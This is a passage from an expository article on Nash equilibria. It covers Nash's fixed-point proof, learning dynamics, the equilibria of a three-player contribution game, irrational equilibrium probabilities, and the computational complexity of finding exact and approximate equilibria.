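The graph of best responses against x lies along the bottom, rises vertically to the top at 0.211, and drops vertically back to the bottom at 0.789. It meets the diagonal, where the response equals x, at 0, 0.211 and 0.789, and these are the game's symmetric equilibria. If players always broke ties in favour of contributing, the vertical segments would disappear, along with the crossings at 0.211 and 0.789. In Jordan's game, a rule that breaks ties in favour of one action removes the only fixed point.

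### The proof by Brouwer's theorem

In 1951, Nash gave a second proof, which he called "a considerable improvement". It uses Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous function from a nonempty compact convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself has a fixed point. In one dimension this is easy to see, because the graph of a continuous function from [0,1] to itself cannot go from the left side of the unit square to the right side without meeting the diagonal.

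We cannot apply Brouwer's theorem to best responses directly, because they jump. Nash instead defined a function that shifts each player's mixture gradually towards actions that would do better than the mixture itself. For each action a_i, let

g_i(a_i) = max(0, u_i(a_i, σ_-i) − u_i(σ)),

which is what player i would gain by switching to a_i for certain, or 0 if switching would not help. The new probability of a_i is

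σ'_i(a_i) = (σ_i(a_i) + g_i(a_i)) / (1 + G_i),

where G_i is the sum of g_i over all of player i's actions. Dividing by 1 + G_i makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The function that takes σ to σ' is continuous, because the gains change continuously and the denominator is never less than 1. By Brouwer's theorem, it has a fixed point.

The fixed points of this map are exactly the equilibria. If σ is an equilibrium, no action offers a gain, so every g_i(a_i) is 0 and the map leaves σ unchanged. Conversely, suppose that σ is a fixed point. Player i's payoff is an average over the actions they use, so at least one of these actions earns no more than the average. For this action g_i is 0, so its new probability is its old probability divided by 1 + G_i. The probability is positive and does not change, so G_i must be 0. Player i therefore cannot gain by switching to any action. The same argument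 applies to every player, so σ is an equilibrium.

Here is one step of the map in the contribution game, starting with each player contributing with probability 0.5. Contributing yields 1.25, abstaining yields 0.75, and the half-half mixture yields 1. So g_i(C) = 0.25 and g_i(N) = 0, and the new probability of contributing is

(0.5 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

All three players move to 0.6. Another step takes them to about 0.66, and if we keep applying the map, they approach 0.789.

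If the game treats the players alike and they all start with the same strategy, the map gives them all the same new strategy. Nash used this to prove that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, one that is unchanged by every symmetry of the game. The symmetric profiles form a compact convex set, and the map takes each of them to a symmetric profile, so by Brouwer's theorem the map has a fixed point in that set, which is a symmetric equilibrium.

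Yanovskaya writes in *Nash theorem (in game theory)* that all known proofs of the theorem rely on a fixed-point theorem. One reason, for games with three or more players, is that we can encode a discrete version of Brouwer's fixed-point problem in a game so that finding an equilibrium also solves that problem, according to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007).

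### The map is not a method of play

The proof only requires the map to have a fixed point. Applying the map repeatedly does not always lead to one, although it looks like a plausible way to learn. Consider matching pennies, in which player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 0.5. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.55 and player 2 with probability 0.5. Player 1 has nothing to gain by switching, so the map leaves player 1's probability at 0.55. Player 2 could gain 0.1 by switching to tails, so the map lowers player 2's probability of heads to 0.5/1.1, or about 0.455. The next step moves player 1's probability to 0.5 and player 2's to about 0.417. Over these two steps, the players' distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.05 to about 0.068 and then to about 0.083.

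*Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Misiurewicz, 2007) describes Nash's function as a "better response map" and studies its repeated application in games with two players and two actions each. *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games* (Kitchens, 2008) reports three classes of behaviour. The behaviour is trivial if a player has a dominant strategy, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Games like matching pennies have elliptic dynamics, which involve rotation. In games like chicken, the dynamics are hyperbolic, so points near an equilibrium can move toward it in some directions and away from it in others.

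Even the smooth approach to 0.789 in the contribution game depends on perfect symmetry. Suppose player 1 contributes with probability 0.80 and the others with probability 0.78. Contributing then earns player 1 about 0.03 more than abstaining, but earns each of the others about 0.004 less than abstaining. The map therefore raises player 1's probability and lowers the other two, moving them further from player 1's.

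### All the equilibria of the contribution game

To find every equilibrium, we can go through the possible supports (the sets of actions that the players use) and, for each one, delete all other actions. *A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria* (2025) notes that any equilibrium becomes totally mixed once we delete its unused actions, meaning that every player gives positive probability to every remaining action. We then check that nobody would gain by using a deleted action.

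A player in the contribution game contributes when the chance that exactly one of the others contributes is above 1/3, abstains when it is below 1/3, and is indifferent when it equals 1/3.

If nobody mixes, this chance is either 0 or 1. At (N,N,N) it is 0 for everyone, so abstaining is each player's best response and the profile is an equilibrium. The three profiles with exactly two contributors are also equilibria, because each contributor faces one other contributor and does best to contribute, while the third player faces two and does best to abstain. The other pure profiles are not equilibria, since a lone contributor would rather stop and each of three contributors would rather leave the work to the other two.

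No equilibrium has exactly one player mixing. The other two would play pure actions, so the mixing player would again face a chance of 0 or 1 and would not be indifferent between actions.

Suppose players 2 and 3 mix and player 1 does not. If player 1 abstains, player 2 is indifferent only if x_3 = 1/3, and player 3 only if x_2 = 1/3. The chance that exactly one of them contributes is then 4/9, so player 1 would rather contribute. If player 1 contributes for certain, player 2 is indifferent only if x_3 = 2/3, and player 3 only if x_2 = 2/3. The chance that exactly one of them contributes is again 4/9, so player 1 still prefers to contribute, and this is an equilibrium. Two more equilibria have player 2 or player 3 as the certain contributor.

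If all three players mix, each pair of opponents must satisfy the equation of the hyperbola. Writing y_i for 1 − 2·x_i, the three conditions are

y_1·y_2 = y_1·y_3 = y_2·y_3 = 1/3.

None of the y_i can be 0, so dividing one equation by another shows that all three are equal. Their common value is 1/√3 or −1/√3, and therefore

x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1/2 ± √3/6.

The game has nine equilibria in total:

| Probabilities of contributing | Number of equilibria | Expected payoffs |
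|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, in any order | 3 | 2, 2, 3 in the same order |
| 1, 2/3, 2/3, in any order | 3 | 5/3, 2, 2 in the same order |
| about 0.211 each | 1 | about 0.134 each |
| about 0.789 each | 1 | about 1.866 each |

The maximum number of regular equilibria for three players with two actions each is nine, according to *Sample games*, a list of examples supplied with the game-analysis software Gambit. Regular equilibria are isolated and survive small changes to the payoffs, as all nine do here. The symmetric equilibria also fit one of six categories in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, the category for symmetric three-player games with one pure and two mixed symmetric equilibria.

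### Irrational probabilities

All the payoffs in the contribution game are integers, but the probabilities in the last two equilibria involve √3, so they are irrational. Orzech and Rinard (2025) point out in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* that in a two-player game with rational payoffs, every equilibrium has a rational counterpart with the same supports. Once we fix the supports, the conditions for a two-player equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, with rational coefficients, and if such a system has a solution, it has a rational one. With three players, the conditions contain products such as x_2·x_3, and substituting one equation into another can produce a quadratic.

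The contribution game also has rational equilibria, so its players could avoid irrational probabilities. Orzech and Rinard construct a three-player game where this is impossible. Each player has two actions, every payoff is 0, 1 or 2, and the game has only one equilibrium. If x_i is the probability that player i takes their first action, the three indifference conditions are

2·x_2 − x_2·x_3 = 1,

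x_1 + 2·x_3 − x_1·x_3 = 1,

3·x_1·x_2 = 1.

Solving the first for x_2 and the second for x_1, then substituting both into the third, leaves x_3² + 3·x_3 − 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is x_3 = (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303. The other two probabilities, about 0.566 and 0.589, also involve √13.

Orzech and Rinard prove that every game with three players, two actions each and integer payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities can be written using arithmetic and square roots. For every number of players from four up, they also give a game with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 whose only equilibrium has probabilities that cannot be written using arithmetic and roots of any order. In the four-player game, each probability solves an equation of degree six. A computer can approximate such numbers as closely as we like, but it cannot store them as fractions, and drawing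 an action with exactly the right probability is harder than with rational probabilities. Programs therefore usually look for profiles in which every player's regret is small.

Irrational probabilities already appeared in the three-player game of one-card poker that Nash solved with Shapley. A player opens by making the first bet, and the others can then call by matching it. If anyone bets, the players with the highest hand among those who bet split the pot equally. If nobody bets, the players take back their initial stakes.

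Dominance and proofs by contradiction reduced most of the probabilities that describe the players' behaviour to 0, leaving four to calculate. The first player's probability of opening with a high card is

α = (21 − √321)/10 ≈ 0.308,

which is the smaller solution of 5α² − 21α + 6 = 0. The larger one is about 3.9, too big for a probability. The other three probabilities follow from α. The first player therefore passes on a high card more than two times out of three, and never opens with a low one. If the first player passes, the second opens with probability 0.826 on a high card and 0.044 on a low one. If both pass, the third always opens with a high card and bluffs with a low one with probability 0.635. This is the game's only equilibrium, and only the last player, who sees what the others do before making a first move, has a positive expected payoff in it.

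### How complicated can the set of equilibria be?

Nash observed in 1951 that the equilibria of a game form a closed set, made of pieces of algebraic varieties. A real algebraic variety is the set of real solutions to a system of polynomial equations, such as a circle, a sphere or a curve that crosses itself. Datta proved in *Universality of Nash Equilibria* that every real algebraic variety is isomorphic to the set of totally mixed equilibria of some three-player game, and also of some game with more players, each with two actions.

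"Isomorphic" is used loosely here to mean that we may stretch and bend the shape continuously, as long as polynomial equations and inequalities describe the change, and thicken it by adding dimensions. A circle could therefore correspond to a tube of equilibria instead of a closed curve.

When a player mixes, the payoffs from their actions must be equal, which gives polynomial equations in the other players' probabilities. The proof relies on being able to give these equations any coefficients by choosing the payoffs. The equations contain products of different players' probabilities but no powers of a single probability x, so Datta builds these powers in steps. In the version with two actions per player, one equation makes a second player's probability q equal to x, and another makes a third player's probability equal to x·q, which is x². Further players supply higher powers. In the three-player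 version, the probabilities of extra actions represent the intermediate results.

For a small circle placed suitably inside the space of probabilities, the general construction needs three players with 3, 8 and 9 actions, or five players with two actions each. Datta also shows that for any polynomial of degree d, there is a three-player game in which the possible probabilities of player 1's first action, across all totally mixed equilibria, are exactly the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1. Player 1 needs two actions, and each of the others needs d/2 + 1, rounded up. A three-player game with enough actions can therefore have equilibrium probabilities that no formula using only arithmetic and nth roots can express, though it may also have simpler equilibria in which some actions go unused.

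These shapes occur only when the payoffs satisfy exact relationships. For almost all choices of payoffs, the number of equilibria is finite and odd, a result that Datta attributes to John Harsanyi (1973). The contribution game, for example, has nine. But the exceptional payoffs can also arise in realistic games. In Datta's game with two actions per player, many players' payoffs depend on the actions of only two or three other players, as happens when people interact only with their neighbours.

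### Choosing an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but players still have to choose the same one. In the contribution game, three equilibria have exactly two contributors. If player 2 follows (C,N,C), player 3 follows (C,C,N), and player 1 contributes as both expect, the result is (C,N,N), which is not an equilibrium. The players also disagree about which of these three equilibria is best, because the abstainer gets 3 and each contributor gets 2.

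Nash called a game "solvable" if replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from another equilibrium always gives an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are solvable, and each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game. For other games, Nash's theory often doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will choose. In one of his examples with two pure equilibria, he noted that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards one of them, though his equilibrium conditions do not single it out.

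In a symmetric equilibrium, the players don't have to settle who plays which part, but this can lower their total payoff. If everyone contributes with probability 0.789, the expected total payoff is about 5.6, compared with 7 when exactly two players contribute. The players must still choose between this equilibrium and the two other symmetric ones, in which they get little or nothing.

An equilibrium can also be unstable, as Nash showed with another example. Two players each choose between a and b, and both get 1 if both choose a and 0 otherwise. Both choosing b is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose a, a is the only best response.

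### Do players arrive at an equilibrium?

Repeated best responding may reach an equilibrium quickly or never settle. In the three-player contribution game, if everyone starts with a pure action and then best responds to the others' last actions, the players reach an equilibrium in at most one step. From (C,N,N), for example, they move to (N,C,C) and stay there. In Jordan's game, however, three players who start with heads all switch to tails, then all switch back, and keep alternating forever.

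Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the difficulty extends beyond best responding. They considered rules that adjust each player's mixture continuously over time. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends only on everyone's current mixture and that player's own payoffs. They proved that no smooth uncoupled rule guarantees stable convergence to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium.

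Jordan's game shows why. In its equilibrium, all three players choose heads with probability 0.5. Suppose player 3 received about 1.22 instead of 1 for choosing heads when player 1 chooses tails. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 would have to choose heads with probability 0.55, so the equilibrium would become (0.55, 0.5, 0.5). A rule that always converges to equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's adjustment cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must stay at rest at (0.55, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game too, where that point is not an equilibrium.

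The same argument works for any small deviation by any one player, so nobody corrects their own deviation while the others are at 0.5. If we approximate the rule near the equilibrium by a 3 × 3 matrix, the diagonal entries, which measure how players respond to their own deviations, are all zero. The eigenvalues, which determine whether deviations shrink or grow, have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so they also sum to zero. They therefore can't all have negative real parts, which they would need for the equilibrium to be stable in the required sense.

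Hart and Mas-Colell compare this with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that rational players who know their own payoffs and what the others are doing must be in equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses the same information but cannot guarantee that players reach an equilibrium.

Letting players use one another's payoffs helps only in part. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied a two-player variant of rock-paper-scissors published by Kohlberg and Mertens in 1986. They proved that no continuous rule converges to exactly the set of this game's equilibria if the next move depends only on the current profile and involves no chance, whether or not players use one another's payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this result uses a strict definition of convergence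 and a game with exceptional payoffs. Under a weaker definition, the trivial rule of choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game, but someone must first compute that equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps converges in every game, unless equilibria are easy to compute.

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, review results showing that players who remember recent play and experiment at random can get close to equilibrium in every finite game without knowing one another's payoffs. Having many players can also help. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are enough players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small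 fraction of the generic games that have one.

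## How do size and computation grow with the number of players?

Nash's theorem covers any finite game, but the payoff table soon becomes too large to write down as players are added. If k players have m actions each, there are m^k action profiles with k payoffs each, so the table contains k·m^k numbers. With two actions per player, that is 24 numbers for 3 players, 10,240 for 10 and 20,971,520 for 20. For 50 players it is about 5.6 × 10^16, which at eight bytes per number would fill about 450,000 one-terabyte drives. The table grows much more slowly when actions are added instead of players. A two-player game with 20 actions each needs only 800 numbers.

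Given the table, a best response to σ_-i is easy to find, because one pass through player i's m^k payoffs gives the expected payoff of every action. One pass through the whole table gives every player's regret, which is enough to check whether a profile is an equilibrium.

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Finding a best response meets this standard with any number of players, but only because the input is so long. Nobody could supply the input for a game with 50 players. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, say that many problems about multiplayer games are easy "for the wrong reason".

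### Compact descriptions

The 20,971,520 payoffs of a general 20-player game with two actions per player can all vary independently, so no shorter list of numbers can describe every such game. A compact description works only if the payoffs follow a pattern.

In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours in a network. If every player has m actions and d neighbours, each player's payoff table contains m^(d+1) numbers. The other players can still matter indirectly, by influencing what the neighbours do.

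In a polymatrix game, every pair of players plays a two-player game. Each player uses the same action in all their games and adds up the payoffs:

u_i(a) = Σ_{j≠i} u_ij(a_i, a_j).

Twenty players form 190 pairs. If players have two actions each, every pair needs eight numbers, for a total of 1,520. Describing a game by pairs assumes that the effect of one opponent's action does not depend on what another opponent does. The three-player contribution game does not meet this assumption. If player 2 starts to contribute, player 1's gain from contributing rises by 3 when player 3 abstains, but falls by 3 when player 3 contributes.

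In a polymatrix game, a player's expected payoff from each action contains no products of different opponents' probabilities. The boundaries between best-response regions are therefore flat with any number of players, and correlation between the opponents' actions makes no difference to the player.

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on which players choose it. If all players also have the same payoff function, as in the contribution game, the game is symmetric.

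| Description | Numbers for 20 players with two actions each |
|---|---|
| Full table | 20,971,520 |
| Polymatrix game | 1,520 |
| Anonymous game | 800 |
| Graphical game on a ring, with two neighbours each | 160 |
| Symmetric game | 40 |

Anonymous games with more than two actions per player stay manageable as players are added, as long as the number of actions is fixed. According to *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014), the number of payoffs in a game with k players and m actions each then grows at most in proportion to k^m. A game with 50 players and three actions each has 191,250 payoffs.

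### A contribution game with 50 players

Suppose 50 players each decide whether to contribute at a cost of 1, and everyone receives 10 if at least 25 contribute. Player 1's contribution changes whether everyone receives the 10 only if exactly 24 of the other 49 contribute, so contributing is a best response when the probability that this happens is at least 1/10.

There are 2^49, or about 560 trillion, opponent profiles. We can avoid listing them by building up the distribution of the number of contributors one player at a time. Let P(r) be the probability that exactly r of the players included so far contribute. Adding a player who contributes with probability x changes this to

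P'(r) = (1 − x)·P(r) + x·P(r − 1).

There are two ways to reach r contributors. Either there were already r and the new player abstains, or there were r − 1 and the new player contributes.

For example, take three opponents who contribute with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9:

| Players included | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | | | |
| first | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| first two | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
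| all three | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

With 49 opponents, this method calculates only 1,274 probabilities. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use it for congestion games, in which a player's payoff from using a resource, such as a road, depends on how many players use it.

Player 1 needs the whole distribution of the number of other contributors, not just its average. If the other 49 players each contribute with probability 0.5, the chance that exactly 24 do is about 0.112. Contributing then has an expected payoff of 5.12 and abstaining 5. If instead 24 of them contribute with probability 0.9 and 25 with probability 0.1, the expected number of contributors falls only from 24.5 to 24.1, but the chance of exactly 24 rises to 0.193 because the total is more predictable.

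Any profile with exactly 25 contributors is an equilibrium of this game, since each contributor is needed and an extra contribution would add no benefit. If all 50 players contribute with the same probability p, they are indifferent when the chance of exactly 24 contributors among the other 49 players is 1/10. This happens when p is about 0.454 or 0.526, which gives two more equilibria.

### When the expected payoff is hard to compute

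In most compact descriptions that researchers use, expected payoffs are easy to compute. In a graphical game, we only need to go through the neighbours' actions. In a polymatrix game, we calculate the expected payoff for each pair separately and add the results.

Expected payoffs can also be computed in polynomial time when a player receives the highest payoff from any of their two-player games instead of the sum. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left this case open, and Dai (2025) solved it in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* by sorting the possible payoffs from highest to lowest. For each payoff, we multiply the probability that it occurs by the probability that no other game yields more. The second probability is itself a product because the opponents act independently.

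Dai also shows that other ways of combining the payoffs make the problem NP-hard. Suppose 100 opponents each choose "true" or "false" with probability 1/2, and player 1 can make a bet that pays 1 if these values satisfy a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. The payoff at any one profile is easy to compute, but the expected payoff is positive exactly when some assignment of values satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is an NP-complete problem. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a proposed proof of "yes" is quick to check, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest of these.

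Finding an exact best response can therefore be hard too. If player 1 always gets 0 for not betting, then not betting is a best response only if no assignment satisfies the formula. An approximate best response is much easier to find, because player 1 can simulate the opponents' choices and average the results. With ten thousand simulations, the standard error of the estimated expected payoff is at most 0.005. Player 1 will probably miss a single satisfying assignment out of 2^100, but the regret is negligible.

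### Finding one equilibrium: PPAD

Finding an equilibrium is harder than finding a best response, even with a complete table. The main exception is two-player zero-sum games. Roughgarden (2018) explains in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* how to solve them by linear programming. Player 1 chooses the mixture with the highest guaranteed payoff v. For each of player 2's actions, one linear constraint requires that player 1's payoff against it be at least v.

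This method does not extend to three-player zero-sum games. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has a single action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. This does not change the equilibria for the original players, so finding an equilibrium is at least as hard in three-player zero-sum games as in general two-player games.

Researchers measure the difficulty of finding an equilibrium with a class called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. NP-completeness is not the right measure because every game has an equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial.

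PPAD is based on a puzzle about paths in a network of one-way links between 2^100 nodes. Each node has at most one link coming in and at most one going out, and a short program computes the next and previous nodes, if any. We start at a node with a link going out but none coming in. If we follow the links, we can never return to a node we have visited, because it would need one more incoming link than it has. The network is finite, so the path must end. The task is to find an endpoint other than the start, but following the path could take up to 2^100 − 1 steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such network.

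A problem is in PPAD if we can efficiently translate it into this puzzle. It is PPAD-complete if we can also efficiently translate every problem in PPAD into it, so a fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would solve them all. Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Finding a profile in which no player's regret exceeds a given ε is also PPAD-complete for any fixed number of players, if ε can be very small. Nobody has determined whether PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, and results in papers from late 2026 still depend on the assumption that they cannot.

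For two players, the Lemke-Howson algorithm of 1964 finds an equilibrium by following a path from an artificial starting point, changing the actions in use at each step. In games without exceptional ties, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, which determines whether paths end or start there. An index of +1 is necessary for stability under many models of learning. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is equivalent to a version of the puzzle that accepts only the end of a path, not the start of another one. This is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of either index, and may be harder.

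Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when a game has a compact description. For some polymatrix games, it is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) proves hardness for anonymous games by translating polymatrix games into them. Do Dinh and Hollender (2024), in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*, found the same difficulty in games where players decide whether to provide a good that benefits their neighbours in a network. The 50-player contribution game is easier because it is symmetric and has only two actions. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that equilibria of symmetric games can be computed efficiently when there are many players relative to the number of actions.

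### Exact equilibria with three or more players: FIXP

Some games with three or more players have only equilibria that involve irrational probabilities. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, introduced the class FIXP for problems of this kind. It contains the problems that amount to finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum, with rational constants. The map Nash used to prove existence from Brouwer's theorem is such a function, so finding an equilibrium is in FIXP. They also proved that the problem is FIXP-complete for three players, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class.

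If the function whose fixed point is sought may multiply unknowns only by constants, its graph consists of flat pieces, and this restricted form of FIXP equals PPAD. The difference between two and three players again comes from products of unknown probabilities.

A computer can still approximate an irrational equilibrium, either by finding a profile in which every player has low regret or by finding one whose probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium. In a two-player game, low enough regret guarantees that a profile is close to an exact equilibrium, and the regret required can be written with a manageable number of decimal places. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that with three players, a profile can have astronomically small regret while one of its probabilities differs by almost 1 from its value in the game's only equilibrium.

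Such tiny numbers can arise through repeated squaring. A game can force one probability to be the square of another, as in Datta's constructions. After ten squarings, 1/2 becomes about 10^−308, and each further squaring doubles the exponent.

Finding a profile close to an exact equilibrium is therefore a different and apparently harder problem than finding one with low regret. Etessami and Yannakakis connected it to the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of given integers is at most a given integer. When they wrote, researchers had been trying since the 1970s to determine whether this problem is in NP. An efficient way to estimate even one equilibrium probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 would also solve the square-root sum problem efficiently. The difficulty remains even when we know which actions the players use, whereas in a two-player game that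 knowledge would leave only linear equations and inequalities to solve.

### Asking for a particular kind of equilibrium

Many applications need an equilibrium with a particular property, such as a minimum expected payoff for every player. The three-player contribution game has an equilibrium in which every player's expected payoff is at least 2, but none in which it is at least 2.1 for everyone. Nash's theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium with the required property exists.

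For two players, many yes-or-no questions about equilibria are NP-complete. A proof of "yes" can list the actions each player uses, and linear programming can then check whether a suitable equilibrium exists. With three or more players, the conditions that remain once the actions are listed contain products of probabilities, and *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) reports that many such questions are ∃R-hard. The class ∃R, pronounced "exists R", contains the questions that we can efficiently translate into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Schaefer and Štefankovič showed in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals* that questions about equilibria can be as hard as any question in ∃R.

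With a full payoff table, we can easily decide whether a game has a pure equilibrium by checking every profile. For compact descriptions in general, the problem is NP-complete, according to *Avoiding the Worst* (2026). Potential games, which include the contribution game, always have a pure equilibrium. Players who switch one at a time to better actions eventually reach one, though this may take exponentially many switches. Yannakakis (2008) describes the class PLS, which covers problems of finding a point that no single permitted change can improve.

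### How much does accepting some regret help?

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden argue that an equilibrium that is hard to compute is an implausible model of behaviour, and quote Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." But hardness results concern worst-case games, and real markets may be easier. Real players may also accept a small regret, so the argument is stronger if approximate equilibria are also hard to find.

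If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a simple construction keeps both players' regrets at or below 1/2 in any two-player game. Let a be any action for player 1, b a best response to a by player 2, and c a best response to b by player 1. Player 1 mixes equally between a and c, and player 2 plays b. Player 1 can gain at most 1/2 by switching because c, a best response to b, is played at least half the time. The same limit holds for player 2 because b is a best response to a, which player 1 plays at least half the time. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered the guarantee to about 0.3095 with a more elaborate polynomial-time method.

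For any fixed ε, we can also find an ε-equilibrium in time that is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. If we draw a large enough sample of actions from each player's equilibrium mixture and use the sample frequencies as new mixtures, every action's expected payoff stays nearly the same. With N actions per player, a sample size proportional to (log N)/ε² is enough. Some ε-equilibrium therefore uses at most that many actions per player, and we can find it by searching through all the mixtures that samples of this size can produce.

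This method may be close to the best possible. Aviad Rubinstein proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) that no method is substantially faster for a small enough fixed ε, assuming that the path puzzle takes nearly exponential time. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, extended this to errors that shrink as the game grows, under the same assumption and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. If the conjecture is true, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which most players, though not necessarily all, have low regret in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture.

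The assumption about the path puzzle remains unproved. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude reported refutations of a similar assumption about logical formulas. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the algorithms in these preprints save too little time to contradict the assumption about the path puzzle.

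The known guarantees on regret get worse as the number of players grows. The best three-player guarantee that Deng and colleagues report is about 1/2. A standard method extends a guarantee of α to games with one more player, but weakens it to 1/(2 − α). This gives about 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five, and the values approach 1 as more players are added. A guarantee of 1 is worthless because regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale.

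Deng and colleagues showed that, if the path puzzle takes nearly exponential time, then for any error below 1, even 0.99, there is some fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method always achieves that error. Their proof translates a game into a larger one in which the average payoff is always low. Unless a profile of the larger game yields an approximate equilibrium of the original, every player can get a payoff of almost 1 by deviating, and so has a large regret.

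In these hard games the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows. If instead the number of actions is fixed and the number of players grows, trying every combination of probabilities on a grid can find a profile in which most players have low regret. The time this takes is polynomial only relative to the size of the full payoff table. With 20 players, two actions each and 11 possible probabilities per player, there are about 7 × 10^20 combinations to try.

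## What if the players' choices are not independent?

To find player i's best response, we compare the payoffs from i's different actions while holding a_-i fixed. The usual reason for holding a_-i fixed is that player i controls only a_i, and the others choose without seeing it. Their actions will be the same whatever player i does, so player i can only look for the action that does best against them. A player may still believe that two opponents' actions are correlated with each other, as in the example of the two towns.

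This reasoning relies on four assumptions:

- no shared constraint: one player's choice never makes another player's action unavailable;
- no shared signal: the players do not act on related pieces of information;
- no inference: a player's own choice gives them no evidence about what the others will do;
- no joint deviation: players change their strategies alone, not by agreement.

Theorists have relaxed each assumption, and each change leads to a different notion of equilibrium.

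### Shared constraints

A supermarket shopper can buy only what they can afford, which depends on what their employer pays them and on prices, which other people's choices determine. Dasgupta and Maskin use this example in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem* to explain why the economist Gérard Debreu generalized the definition of a game in his 1952 paper, *A social equilibrium existence theorem*.

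In a generalized game, player i must choose from F_i(a_-i), a subset of A_i that depends on the others' actions. A profile a* is an equilibrium if, for every player i, a*_i belongs to F_i(a*_-i) and no other action in that set would give player i a higher payoff.

Suppose two players each take a share of a cake, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Each player's payoff is their own share. If player 2 takes x_2, player 1 can take anything from 0 to 1 − x_2, and does best by taking 1 − x_2. The same holds for player 2, so every full division of the cake is an equilibrium, including those that give one player everything.

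The definition does not specify what happens if both players try to take 0.7. We can turn this into a normal-form game by letting them claim any shares and giving both 0 if the claims total more than 1. Every full division is still an equilibrium, but now (1,1) is one too, because neither player can gain by claiming less. In the generalized game, (1,1) is impossible because a player whose opponent takes the whole cake has to take 0.

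Debreu proved that a generalized game has an equilibrium in pure strategies under conditions much like those in Nash's proof. Each A_i must be a compact convex set in finitely many dimensions. Payoffs must be continuous, and averaging two of a player's actions must never give that player less than the worse of the two. The new condition is that F_i(a_-i) must be nonempty and convex and vary continuously with a_-i. To see why continuity matters, suppose player 1 wants the largest number possible and may choose anything from 0 to 1 if player 2 chooses 0, but only 0 otherwise. Player 2 wants to match player 1's number. This game has no equilibrium. If player 2 chooses 0, player 1 chooses 1, and player 2 would rather choose 1. If player 2 chooses anything else, player 1 must choose 0, and player 2 would rather choose 0.

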